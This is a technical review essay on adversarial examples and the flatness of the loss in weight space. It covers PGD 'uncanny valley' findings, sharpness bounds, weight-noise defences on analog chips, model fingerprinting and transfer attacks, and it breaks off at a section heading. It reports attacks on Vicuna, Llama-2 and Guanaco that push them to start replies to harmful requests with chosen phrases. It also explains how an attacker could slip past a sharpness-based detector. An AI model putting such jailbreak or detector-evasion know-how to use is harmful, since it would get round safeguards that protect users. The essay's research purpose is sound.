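On ordinary image classifiers, a PGD attack that runs to the end usually stops where the loss has almost no curvature in the last layer's weights. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) found this by measuring relative sharpness at every step of an attack, and a 2025 paper by the same four people proposed an explanation. But low curvature is not the same as a flat loss, and whether the loss is flat there depends on which label is used to compute it.

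### Sharpness along an attack

Walter and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional network (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They attacked the test images with ten-step PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 3%) of its range. The attack continued after the predicted label changed. At every step, they computed the relative sharpness of the last layer from its closed form and averaged it over the images. They rescaled each network's curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show when sharpness rises and falls but not which network is sharper.

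On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose in all four networks until about step 3 of the attack, then fell almost to zero. The true-label loss kept growing before levelling off in the tens. Walter and colleagues call this region an "uncanny valley" because the loss surface is very flat even though the predicted label is wrong. A single large step, as in FGSM, often left the image in a sharp region.

On CIFAR-100, the unattacked images were already in a fairly sharp region, so sharpness rose much less before it fell. Walter and colleagues connect this with the networks' poorer test performance on CIFAR-100. The attacks still ended in a very flat region. Before rescaling, sharpness was in the thousands on CIFAR-100, compared with the tens or low hundreds on CIFAR-10. Part of that gap must come from the measure, because the squared norm of the last layer adds up 100 class vectors instead of 10.

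### Why sharpness rises and then falls

The closed form contains the factor $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$, which is large when the model is undecided and close to zero when it is confident. In their 2025 paper, Walter and colleagues use this to explain the curve. The attack starts at an image that the model classifies correctly and confidently. It then crosses the decision boundary, where two labels tie and the curvature peaks, and ends where the model is confidently wrong. (The length of the features also changes along the way, so the peak needn't fall exactly on the boundary.)

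The slope of the loss behaves differently from its curvature. The table shows this for a two-class model at three points along an attack. The margin is the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, and the slopes are last-layer gradient lengths for features of length 1. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Point on the attack | Margin | Curvature factor | Slope of true-label loss | Slope of loss on the wrong label |
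|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked image | −6 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 1.41 |
| Decision boundary | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| End of the attack | 30 | $2\times10^{-13}$ | 1.41 | $1\times10^{-13}$ |

At the end of the attack, the true-label loss, which the attack is meant to raise, has almost no curvature, but its slope is as steep as it can get. Only the loss on the wrong label that the model predicts is flat in both slope and curvature. The 2025 paper says that gradients nearly vanish in the valley, which is correct for the predicted-label loss but wrong for the true-label loss. The true-label loss probably stops growing because the pixels reach their limits, which can happen after only four steps of 2/255.

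Walter and colleagues also estimated relative sharpness in the four layers before the last one in a WideResNet, using 500 images, and found the same rise and fall in each. They also prove that curvature vanishes for several other common losses as the model's confidence in the correct label grows. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* derives a similar closed form for convolution filters whose outputs are averaged over the image to give the logits. In this form, the average image patch entering the layer replaces the features.

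The valley also seems to extend to inputs around the attacked images. In slides on the 2024 paper, Walter and colleagues report sampling points around these images. Sharpness at these points was low, about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1.

### Adversarially trained models and language models

Adversarial training moves the flat region further from the original image. Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets against attacks of eight strengths, from 1/255 to 8/255, and then attacked them with 20 steps and a limit of 12/255. For models trained at 1/255 to 3/255, sharpness rose and fell as usual but peaked later in the attack. At 4/255 and 5/255, the peak came later still. Attacks on models trained above 5/255 were still in the sharp region when they ended. With 50 steps and a limit of 24/255, attacks reached flat regions on these models too.

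This fits the explanation based on confidence. A robust model's confidence in the correct label falls slowly as the perturbation grows, so an attack of ordinary strength ends near the decision boundary, where the top two labels score about equally. If so, though neither paper tests this, attacks on robust models should have smaller margins and survive weight noise less often than attacks on ordinary models, unless the robust model's margins are also less sensitive to noise.

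The 2024 paper also measured sharpness in three language models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, on 100 harmful requests from a benchmark. The targeted attacks tried to make each model begin its reply with a particular phrase. Relative sharpness, averaged over tokens, rose and then slowly declined for Vicuna. This pattern was weaker for Guanaco, and sharpness stayed comparatively high for Llama-2. Sharpness clearly rose and then fell for some prompts in each model, but the averages remained in the thousands.

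Walter and colleagues suggest that attacks on text are weaker because text is discrete, and that safety training acts like adversarial training. They expect stronger attacks to reach flat regions in language models too. The closed form suggests a simpler explanation for the high averages. Sharpness approaches zero only if the model is nearly certain of every token it is scored on, and a single token it is unsure about can keep the average high.

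### Scaling the last layer

Walter and colleagues changed sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2.5, 5, 10 and 50. A larger factor gives lower sharpness. They attacked the original network with 25 PGD steps, each of Euclidean length 0.001, and then computed the loss of every scaled network along the same path. The attack was deliberately weak, and the original network still classified 90.33% of the attacked images correctly.

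When the scaling factor was large, the loss of most images hardly rose between the start and the end of the path. In one example, the loss rose from the first step in the network scaled by 0.5, while in the network scaled by 50 it stayed almost constant and then rose steeply. Walter and colleagues call the almost constant stretch a basin. Images with lower sharpness before the attack had wider basins, and this relation was strong on CIFAR-10 and weaker on CIFAR-100.

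The formula for the loss shows where a basin ends. Let $a$ be the lead of the correct label over its only rival, and $c$ the scaling factor. The true-label loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-ca}\right).$$

Suppose the lead is 3, 1, 0 and then −1 at four points along the path. With $c=1$, the loss rises gradually, from 0.05 to 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31. With $c=50$, it is almost zero at the first two points, 0.69 at the third and 50 at the fourth. The sudden rise happens where the label flips, and scaling can't move that point because it doesn't change any label. At large factors, the width of a basin is therefore the distance to the decision boundary along the attack path.

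I think the experiment changes sharpness only by changing confidence, so it can't separate the two, although Walter and colleagues say it isolates the effect of sharpness. The correlation with basin width has the same problem, since the model classifies images with low sharpness confidently, and those images are presumably further from the boundary.

*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) finds a similar ambiguity in training. With a large learning rate, a small network can reach a given sharpness either by computing a smoother function or by becoming more confident, and some arbitrarily flat solutions fit the training data without generalising.

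Sharpness can reveal little when we compare models. For an adversarially trained ResNet, Walter and colleagues had to use a path 20 times as long, up to a distance of 0.5, and the basins were about 20 times as wide. Yet its Hessian trace was around 1.0, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary network, so the more robust network was slightly sharper by this measure. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher trace to the network's lower confidence.

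Scaling can also make a vulnerable model look robust. Under an attack with ten PGD steps and the usual limit of 8/255, the original ResNet-18 classified none of the images correctly. Multiplying its last layer by 100 and repeating the attack raised accuracy to 93%, the same as on clean images. The scaled network was still vulnerable. Adversarial examples built on the original network worked on scaled ones 100% of the time, as they must, because scaling doesn't change the predicted labels. The new attack failed because the scaled network was saturated. If the correct label leads by 2, scaling increases the lead to 200, and the gradient rounds to zero even in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

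### From sharpness to a bound on input changes

Both papers try to turn low sharpness into a guarantee that small changes to an input cannot raise its loss by much. The argument has three steps:

1. If the feature extractor stretches any input change by at most a factor $\Lambda$, an input change of length $\delta$ moves the features by at most $\Lambda\delta$. For features of length at least $r$, this is a relative change of at most $\Delta=\Lambda\delta/r$.
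2. Swapping the change in features for a change in weights turns this into a relative change of at most $\Delta$ in the last layer's weights.
3. A Taylor expansion bounds the resulting change in loss by $\Delta\|w\|\|g\|+\tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa(w)$ plus a remainder. Here $g$ is the gradient with respect to the last-layer weights $w$, and $\kappa(w)$ is relative sharpness.

Walter and colleagues then assume that the model is at a minimum, which removes the gradient term. For cross-entropy with $k$ classes, $q$ features and inputs of length at most 1, they obtain

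$$\text{rise in loss}\ \le\ \frac{\Lambda^2\delta^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa(w)+\frac{kq\,\Lambda^6\delta^3}{24\,r^3}.$$

When the first term dominates, the loss can rise by at most $\tau$ for any input change shorter than

$$\delta\approx\frac{r}{\Lambda}\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{\kappa(w)}}.$$

A quarter of the sharpness therefore doubles the permitted change. (The papers give a cube root instead of a square root, which doesn't follow from their own inequality.)

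The second term doesn't contain sharpness, so the guaranteed radius stays finite even for a perfectly flat loss. With 10 classes, 512 features and a permitted rise of 1, the radius is at most $0.17\,r/\Lambda^2$. If $\Lambda=10$ and the network has no biases, the features of an input of length 1 are at most 10 long, so the radius is at most 0.017. Realistic networks probably have a much larger $\Lambda$, which would lower this limit further. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound to be tight. Computing $\Lambda$ exactly is NP-hard, as the 2024 paper points out, so in practice one would have to use an estimate that makes the bound even looser.

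A more serious problem is that the published bound leaves out the gradient term. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that the average gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, but the gradient at each example need not be. His counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1, two in class 1 and one in class 0. The best possible model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel out. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on class 1 by 0.00232, over 210 times the 0.000011 that the bound permits.

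Opazo also tested five ResNets on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images each. He moved the last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For moves of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the sharpness term for every image on every network. At 0.1%, the gradient term was typically about ten times the sharpness term. When the loss was allowed to rise by 0.10, the radius calculated from sharpness alone was too large for 24% of the image–network pairs.

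His repair keeps the gradient. If $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, then moving the features by $d$ raises the loss by at most

$$\|g_\phi\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2,$$

where $g_\phi$ is the gradient with respect to the features. This holds for any input and any label, but it covers changes in the features, so a guarantee for the input still needs $\Lambda$. It is nearly exact for tiny changes and loose for larger ones. At 1% of the features' length, the bound was typically 38 times the actual rise.

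Opazo's second objection is that the simplified measure of relative sharpness can change even when the model's predictions don't. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all probabilities unchanged, but it changes $\|w\|^2$ and therefore the sharpness. In his experiments, such a shift multiplied the sharpness term by 100. This affects comparisons between models, but not the ranking of adversarial examples on one model, where the weight factor cancels.

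The original bound leaves out the gradient, so it is useless for the true-label loss at an attacked input, where that loss is steepest. The bound nearly holds for the loss on the attacker's label, which implies that the wrong label resists further small changes to the image, just as the correct label of a confidently classified clean image does.

### Sharpness as a detector of attacks

If attacked images are unusually flat, a threshold on sharpness might detect them. Walter and colleagues tested this with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where a single threshold separated clean from attacked images with 92% accuracy, which hardly varied across five splits of the data. Their slides on the 2024 paper report 95% for a decision tree on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Walter and colleagues call the results in the 2025 paper preliminary, and they did not compare them with other detection methods.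 An obvious comparison would be the model's confidence, which takes less computation and accounts for most of the variation in last-layer sharpness.

An attacker who knows about the detector could probably evade it. As the attack proceeds, sharpness starts at the level of a clean image, rises to a peak and then falls almost to zero, so it must pass through the clean level again on the way down. An attacker who stops there has already changed the label, and the sharpness matches that of a clean image. The 2024 paper argues that stronger attacks are easier to detect, but this is true only if the attacker continues past that point. For language models, the detector would have to flag high sharpness instead of low, since Walter and colleagues found most adversarial prompts in sharp regions.

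### What the flat region implies for survival

Neither paper adds random noise to the weights and checks whether the attacked images keep their wrong labels. The flat region suggests that many would, because their margins are very large. With $k$ classes, the margin of an untargeted attack is at least the true-label loss minus $\log k$. On CIFAR-10, a loss of 30 therefore means a margin of at least 27.7.

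Attacks that stop as soon as they succeed, such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner with confidence set to zero, end near the sharpness peak instead. Pooling them with attacks that use all their iterations would make flatness seem to predict survival, even if survival depended only on the margin.

Within the flat region, sharpness can vary while survival stays the same. Raising the margin from 30 to 40 reduces the curvature factor about 22,000-fold, but attacks at both margins may survive every draw of moderate noise.

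An attack can also be fragile where its loss is flat, if its margin is very sensitive to the weights. Suppose a two-class attack has a margin of 20 that changes linearly with the weights, with a gradient of length 2,000. The Hessian trace of the attack loss is then only 0.008. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the Taylor expansion predicts that the loss will rise by 0.0000004 on average. But this noise shifts the margin with a standard deviation of 20, so the attack fails on 16% of draws and the loss rises by about 1.7 on average. The noise is large enough to move the weights out of the flat region, and the curvature at the original weights doesn't measure how far that region extends.

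*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves the corresponding result for inputs, that a classifier's scores can change arbitrarily fast near a point where its margin is arbitrarily large and its loss is arbitrarily small. The proof uses a score that equals $A$ at that point and falls by $n$ per unit of distance, so the label flips at a distance of $A/n$ however large $A$ is.

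Language models provide some evidence that outputs can also have basins in weight space, meaning regions where they barely change. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights and measured benchmark scores. The scores stayed almost the same up to some noise level and then collapsed, while likelihood-based measures changed smoothly. For Qwen2.5-7B, they estimate with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves its score on a safety benchmark unchanged in over 90% of random directions. The benchmarks used ordinary questions, not adversarial examples, but if attacks behave similarly, the attack loss could rise noticeably under noise without any attack failing.

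## What happens to attack success when the weights are made noisy?

Random noise in the weights usually makes attacks less successful, often with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But no published experiment seems to measure the weight-space sharpness of individual adversarial examples and then check whether the flatter ones survive noise more often. The existing experiments show how much noise attacks tolerate and, in a few cases, whether anything besides the margin matters.

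Noise in the weights can lower attack success in two ways. It can make a finished adversarial example fail, which is what the survival rate measures. It can also hamper an attacker who is still building an example, by corrupting the gradients or scores that guide the search. Only the first effect is relevant to whether sharpness predicts survival, but several experiments measure both together.

### Noise as a defence

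Zhou and colleagues' experiments isolate the first effect, because the attacker creates each example on a noiseless network and the example then stays fixed. The noise hardly affected clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, MNIST or a set of German traffic signs. The table gives the noisy networks' accuracy, in per cent, on images attacked with the Carlini–Wagner method. Without noise, accuracy on these images was close to zero.

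| Confidence setting $\kappa$ | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | Traffic signs, targeted | Traffic signs, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 66.3 | 74.2 | 41.4 | 64.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 58.1 | 1.2 | 55.7 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 48.1 | 0.0 | 45.6 | 0.1 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.5 |

Targeted attacks became almost immune to the noise once their margin reached 5, while untargeted attacks with the same setting mostly failed. The setting requires the wrong label to lead the correct one by at least $\kappa$ in both cases, so on the face of it these are examples with similar margins and very different durability. A difference in sharpness could explain that. (Accuracy counts only images that return to their correct label. A targeted attack that ends on a third label has also failed, so the targeted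 attacks may have been more fragile than the table suggests.)

This comparison may be unreliable, though, because the two attacks probably differed in more than their targets. Any successful targeted example is also a successful untargeted one, so a well-run untargeted search should never need to change the image more. But on CIFAR-10 with $\kappa=10$, the untargeted attack changed images by an average Euclidean distance of 1.03, compared with 0.71 for the targeted attack. On MNIST, the untargeted changes stayed at about 1.2 for all four settings, which suggests that raising $\kappa$ hardly affected the search. Without the measured margin of each example, we can't tell how much of the difference between the attacks' results is due to sharpness.

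The noise also undid most of the damage from PGD. An untargeted 100-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.03 of its range cut the original CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 37.8%. The noisy network reached 76.9% on the same images, recovering about five sixths of the accuracy lost to the attack. With a limit of 0.08, noise raised accuracy from 13.5% to 57.9%, recovering about five eighths of the loss.

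But this attack was weak. Ten PGD steps with a limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) reduced the accuracy of Walter and colleagues' ResNet-18 to zero. PGD attacks run to completion on ordinary networks can reach margins in the tens, and the results for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks suggest that noise of this size would break few of these attacks.

Zhou and colleagues also classified each image by a vote among several noisy copies of a network, but the results are hard to believe. For targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with $\kappa=5$, a single noisy copy was right on 8.9% of images and a vote among ten copies was right on 50.4%. If each of the ten copies were right 8.9% of the time, they would cast less than one correct vote per image on average, which could hardly win on half the images. The copies in the vote probably carried more noise than the single copy. If each new copy was made by adding noise to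 the previous one, the noise would have built up, which would also explain why votes among more copies often did worse. For untargeted attacks with $\kappa=0$, accuracy fell from 65.1% with ten copies to 33.5% with fifty.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked groups of ten separately trained networks and then added noise of various sizes to the weights. Larger noise defeated more of the high-margin attacks, but it lowered accuracy on clean images and on the attacks with $\kappa=0$, which smaller noise had already defeated. A defender who relies on noise therefore has to give up clean accuracy to stop an attacker who aims for a larger margin.

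### A chip with noisy weights

The noise in those experiments came from a random number generator. Lammie and colleagues instead used physical noise from an IBM chip that stores each weight as the electrical conductance of phase-change memory cells and multiplies inside the memory. The weights have both one-off and recurring errors, and the circuits that read out the results add more noise.

They ran a small residual network on the chip to classify CIFAR-10 images, after retraining it with random noise in its weights to help it tolerate the chip. Then they attacked it with PGD and two methods that need no gradient: the Square attack, which changes square patches by trial and error, and the OnePixel attack, which changes a single pixel.

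| Attack built on | Attack tested on | Clean accuracy at test | Noise during the search | New noise at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, 32-bit | Same | 88.4% | None | None |
| Retrained network, 32-bit | Same | 87.8% | None | None |
| Retrained network, 4-bit weights | Same | 86.6% | None, only rounding | None |
| Simulated chip | Same | 84.9% | Yes | At least the recurring part |
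| Simulated chip | Real chip | 84.3% | Yes, simulated | One-off and recurring |

All three attacks succeeded most often on the original network, less often on the retrained one, less often still on the 4-bit version, and least often on the chip. The simulated chip gave results close to those of the real one.

Only part of this drop is due to random noise. The retrained network was harder to attack even in exact arithmetic, so training accounts for the first part of the drop. Rounding to 4 bits lowered attack success further, although it is deterministic and the attacker could predict it. The fair comparison for the chip is therefore with the 4-bit or retrained network, since comparing it with the original network overstates the effect of noise.

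The comparison also mixes two effects of noise. On the simulated chip, the attacker searches for an example under noise, and the finished example is then tested under fresh noise. Noise can mislead the search even for the Square and OnePixel attacks, which don't use gradients, because both compare the model's outputs for slightly different images, and noise can make the worse image look better. Noise during the search may also help the attacker by favouring examples that work across many noise draws, which is why attackers sometimes add it on purpose when they want an attack to work on other models.

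When the noise is recurring, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack doesn't fully separate successful attacks from ordinary errors. The network can classify an unaltered image near the decision boundary correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and that error counts as a successful attack. Such errors raise the measured success rate on noisy hardware, so the chip's real advantage may be somewhat larger than measured.

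### Noise in the weights and noise in the outputs

To find out which noise mattered, Lammie and colleagues simulated the chip with only one kind of noise at a time. They put the noise either in the weights or in the outputs of each block of memory, and made it either one-off or recurring. They adjusted the size of each kind of noise until clean accuracy had fallen by a set amount, 5% or 10%. This is a good control because otherwise the kind of noise that damages the network most would probably also look like the best defence.

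At a 5% loss of accuracy, output noise protected the network from PGD better than weight noise did. When the noise was recurring, output noise also gave better protection on average across the three attacks. One-off and recurring noise gave the same average attack success, but clean accuracy varied more from one simulated chip to the next when the noise was one-off.

The real chip was 4.1 points less accurate than the original network. Attacks succeeded on it more often than on the simulation with output noise alone, but less often than on the simulation with weight noise alone, which had lost slightly more accuracy. Much of the chip's resistance to attack therefore probably comes from noise outside the stored weights. Sharpness could still account for some of that resistance, because adding a random number to an output has much the same effect as adding it to that output's bias. But the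 sharpness measure would have to perturb the biases by the right amount, and most of the measures discussed so far leave them out or give them the same noise as every other weight.

Lammie and colleagues suggest that output noise protects better than weight noise because its size doesn't depend on the input, whereas the effect of weight noise does. They conclude that this dependence matters much more than where the noise is added. Their experiment can't separate these two factors, because all the weight noise depended on the input and none of the output noise did.

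Predicting survival under weight noise also requires accounting for how the noise's effect varies with the input. In the two-class example, weight noise shifted the margin by an amount proportional to the length of the feature vector, so two adversarial examples with equal margins could have different chances of surviving. Output noise in the last layer shifts the margin by the same typical amount for every input. If that were the only noise, the margin would rank the examples by survival almost perfectly, and sharpness would add nothing.

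### Attacks built on the chip itself

Simulations of analog hardware had already suggested that an attacker who doesn't know about the hardware succeeds less often. Lammie and colleagues cite several such studies, along with others that designed attacks to exploit the errors of resistive memory, a related technology. Because none of these studies had used a physical chip like theirs, Lammie and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to their chip and ran the attack on it.

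For PGD, this takes some work, because the attacker needs gradients and the chip doesn't compute them:

1. Send 2,000 random inputs through each block of memory and find the weights that best explain the outputs. This recovers the weights that the chip actually holds, including the one-off errors.
2. Run the current version of the attacked image through the chip, and record the inputs to every layer and the final scores.
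3. Put the recovered weights and recorded values into a copy of the network in ordinary software, and compute the gradient there.
4. Change the image, and repeat from step 2.

They did this for 1,000 test images, and also ran the OnePixel attack, which needs only the final scores, on the chip. Attacks built on the chip succeeded more often on the chip than attacks built on the simulation. Knowledge of the particular chip therefore helped the attacker, and part of the chip's earlier advantage came from the mismatch between simulation and hardware. But the attacks built on the chip succeeded less often than attacks built and tested on the 4-bit digital version.

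The remaining gap could again come from either effect. Estimating the weights from 2,000 operations averages out much of their fluctuation, but the recorded values in step 2 come from a single noisy run. The procedure does not average gradients over repeated runs, which is the standard way to attack a randomised model, so a better attack might narrow the gap further.

Running each finished example on the chip many times would show how much of the gap comes from broken examples. Lammie and colleagues repeated their evaluations ten times, enough to give a rough survival rate for each image, but they report only averages over images. Per-image survival rates, combined with each example's sharpness on the recovered weights, would come close to the missing test.

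They also argue that an attack built on one analog chip is specific to that chip and so useless against many chips at once. They didn't test this on a second chip, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. The simulation didn't include the real chip's particular errors, but attacks built on the simulation still worked on that chip, although less well. Attacks built on one chip may well work on another too.

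In a larger test, Lammie and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was too big for the chip, so they simulated the chip. The attack searched for altered sentences with a similar meaning, and the researchers built and tested each attack on the same platform. Attacks succeeded less often on the simulated chip than on the digital versions, but the simulated chip was also less accurate on unaltered sentences, at 82.0% compared with 85.7% for the retrained network. The attacker again searched under noise, so the result doesn't show how many attacks finished beforehand would fail under noise.

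### Adversarial examples as fingerprints

Fingerprinting uses adversarial examples to recognise stolen models. The owner builds the examples on the original model, where no noise hampers the search. The owner then runs them unchanged on a suspect model, which a thief may have altered, and checks how often it gives the same wrong labels as the original.

In Yang and colleagues' method, AnaFP, the model's owner starts from a training image that the model classifies confidently. A Carlini–Wagner attack finds the smallest change $\delta$ that takes the image to the decision boundary. The owner then multiplies $\delta$ by a factor $\tau>1$, which pushes the image past the boundary and into the region of the wrong label.

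How large $\tau$ must be depends on how much the altered model's scores can move. As with the condition for rounded weights, if no score at the fingerprint changes by more than $e$, the fingerprint survives when its margin is greater than $2e$. Near the boundary, the margin grows roughly in proportion to the extra distance, at a rate $c$ equal to the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the input. This gives

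$$(\tau-1)\,c\,\|\delta\|>2e,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tau>1+\frac{2e}{c\,\|\delta\|}.$$

For example, if $\delta$ has length 0.25, the margin grows by 4 per unit of distance, and the scores can move by 0.5, then $\tau$ must be above 2. (The proof compares the fingerprint's label only with the image's original label. Ruling out a third label requires a margin greater than $2e$ over every other label.) A second condition puts an upper limit on $\tau$ so that independently trained models don't give the same wrong label.

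Yang and colleagues estimate $e$ separately for each fingerprint, from the largest change in any score across a few fine-tuned or distilled copies of the model (distilled copies are new models trained to imitate the original). AnaFP therefore compares each example's margin with its sensitivity to changes in the model, much like the ratio that gave the survival rate in the two-class example. This sensitivity is a shift in scores under retraining rather than a rise in loss under random noise, but it is closely related to sharpness.

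The AnaFP paper also tests a version of the method that gives every fingerprint the same gap between its two highest probabilities, regardless of sensitivity. This version recognised stolen models less reliably than AnaFP, which could mean that sensitivity matters. But AnaFP also discards examples that can't meet both conditions, and the simpler version keeps them, so the discarding may account for the difference. Relaxing the estimate of $e$, by using a lower quantile instead of the maximum, had a negligible effect on the results, which is evidence against a large role for sensitivity.

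### Noise followed by fine-tuning

Both fingerprinting papers include a thief who adds noise to the weights and then fine-tunes the model. Yang and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to 9% of the spread of each layer's weights. For CIFAR-10, they then fine-tuned for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Fine-tuning may repair some of the damage from the noise, and it moves the weights further, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of noise.

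Comparing stolen copies that received both noise and fine-tuning with copies that were only fine-tuned gives some idea of what the noise adds. The score is an AUC, the probability that a random stolen copy matches more fingerprints than a random independent model. On CIFAR-10, AnaFP scored 0.979 after fine-tuning alone and 0.978 after noise and fine-tuning, so the noise made no visible difference. IPGuard, an older method that places its fingerprints near the decision boundary, fell from 0.741 to 0.679, but its score varied by about 0.1 between runs. AKH, which uses inputs the model already misclassifies, had the clearest drop, from 0.848 to 0.716.

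The AUC can be a perfect 1 even when most fingerprints no longer work on the stolen copies. This happens, for example, if every stolen copy matches 30% of the fingerprints and every independent model matches 10%. All seven methods that Yang and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, including the ones that did badly after fine-tuning, had AUCs of at least 0.999 after pruning without retraining. Pruned copies are therefore easy to recognise, but we can't tell from these scores what share of the adversarial examples survived. Yang and colleagues describe the alterations as preserving the model's performance but don't give the altered copies' accuracy on clean images.

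In *IrisFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) place fingerprints at points where the model slightly prefers one label and divides the remaining probability equally among the others. With ten classes, the preferred label gets a probability of 0.30 and each of the other nine gets about 0.08. They argue that a point near where all the decision boundaries meet can have a larger gap between its top two labels than a point near a single boundary, and that this larger gap makes the fingerprint more durable.

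By the last-layer measure of sharpness, these points are about as sharp as a successful attack can be. The factor $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$ is 0.86, out of a maximum of 0.90 for ten classes. Their logit margin is 1.35, and a point with the same margin but only one serious rival class has a factor of 0.33. The sharper point should also be more fragile, because noise can push any of nine rivals into first place instead of just one. If noise lets each rival overtake 1.2% of the time, nine rivals could cause failures up to 11% of the time, compared with 1.2% for one.

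On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the complete method nevertheless had the highest AUC of five methods after noise and fine-tuning. The best of the other four reached 0.962. Geng and colleagues don't say how large the noise was or give the altered models' clean accuracy.

This doesn't show that sharp examples survive, because the method's success didn't come from the position of the points. When Geng and colleagues used the points alone, the AUC over all six kinds of alteration was only 0.691, the lowest of any version they tried. The full method reached 0.893. It groups each point with slightly altered variants, tests the groups on nine altered copies of the model and nine independent models, keeps the groups that best separate the copies from the independent models, and sets a threshold for each group.

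Keeping only the points that did best on the 18 reference models raised the AUC of single points from 0.691 to 0.748 on models not used in the selection. The differences between fingerprints were therefore at least partly stable across sets of models. Some of that stability may reflect how independent models respond to the points, not whether the points survive on altered copies. But if it extends to survival, some adversarial examples are consistently more durable than others, which is necessary for sharpness or anything else to predict which ones will last.

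## Does flatness predict success against other models?

An attacker without access to a target model can build an adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Several papers report that flatter attacks transfer better, and researchers have studied transfer far more than survival under weight noise. The two are related because a target resembles a surrogate whose weights have changed, but this change is much larger than noise and has a structure that noise lacks.

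### A larger and more structured change

Random noise moves each weight a little, independently of the others. Two networks trained from different random seeds differ in almost every weight, and training has shaped those differences. The distance between their weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave, because reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, can give a distant set of weights that computes the same function. If the target has a different architecture, its weights don't correspond to the surrogate's, so no weight change turns one model into the other.

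The Taylor expansion that links sharpness to survival therefore doesn't apply to transfer. An attack can survive every moderate draw of noise and still fail on a target that relies on different features of the image. An attack found in a sharp region can also transfer if both models learned the same features. Fine-tuned language models are an intermediate case, since they keep the original model's architecture and usually stay fairly close to its weights.

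### Noisy and flat surrogates

Random weight noise can help an attacker as well as a defender. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (*LGV*, 2022) built untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 50 steps and changing each pixel by at most 4/255. They tested the attacks on eight other networks, using 2,000 images that all eight classified correctly when unmodified. When they added fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the ResNet-50's weights at every step, the attacks transferred better to all eight networks. Adding noise directly to the pixel gradients didn't help at any noise level they tried.

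The two kinds of noise differ because weight noise reaches the pixel gradient through the network. To first order, a weight change $v$ changes the pixel gradient by $Jv$, where $J$ is the derivative of that gradient with respect to the weights. The noise therefore falls in the pixel directions where the gradients of slightly different networks differ.

Adding new random noise to the surrogate's weights at each attack step is expectation over transformation with one draw per step, so it favours adversarial examples that work on many noisy copies of the surrogate. Selecting examples for survival under weight noise also seems to make them transfer better, though Gubri and colleagues didn't measure the survival rate. The noise had to change from step to step. When they moved the surrogate in one random direction and kept it there for the whole attack, none of the ten directions they tried improved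 transfer.

LGV replaces random noise with further training. It trains the finished surrogate for ten more epochs at a constant, high learning rate, which drives the weights out of the region where they had settled. It saves 40 sets of weights along the way, and the attack uses a different one at each step. The table compares the surrogates. The two sharpness columns give the sharpness of the ordinary loss on 10,000 training images, and the last three columns give attack success rates in per cent.

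| Surrogate | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | ResNet-50 target | DenseNet-201 target | Inception v3 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 558 | 16,258 | 45.3 | 17.5 | 5.3 |
| Original with fresh noise at each step | – | – | 60.6 | 22.9 | 6.6 |
| One LGV network | 168 | 4,295 | usually below the original | usually below the original | usually below the original |
| Average of the 40 sets of weights | 30 | 1,837 | 84.9 | 44.2 | 12.2 |
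| All 40 networks in turn | – | – | 95.4 | 69.3 | 25.3 |

Plots of the loss along random weight directions agree with the Hessian results. At a distance of 100, which is a change of about 0.02 per weight, the loss rose by 6.67 for the original network, 1.12 for single LGV networks and 0.40 for the averaged network.

The averaged network is the flattest and transfers much better than the original, which is consistent with flat surrogates producing durable attacks. However, each single LGV network has about a quarter of the original's trace but is usually a worse surrogate. Gubri and colleagues conclude that a single flat LGV model is not enough. They also show that, to first order, the averaged network has the same pixel gradient as all 40 networks together. It may therefore transfer well because it approximates a varied group of models, not because it is flat.

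The directions in which the networks differ also matter, and a single number such as the trace can't represent them. Adding random noise around the averaged network raised success by 6.9 percentage points on average, and using the 40 LGV networks raised it by a further 16.1. When the differences between LGV networks from a separately trained ResNet-50 were added to the averaged network, success was 8.6 points higher than with random noise, so some directions in weight space are useful even around a different solution.

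All these sharpness values are for the surrogate on clean images, so they don't show whether the attack loss was flat with respect to the weights at any attacked input, or whether the flatter adversarial examples were the ones that transferred.

### Changing the surrogate during the attack

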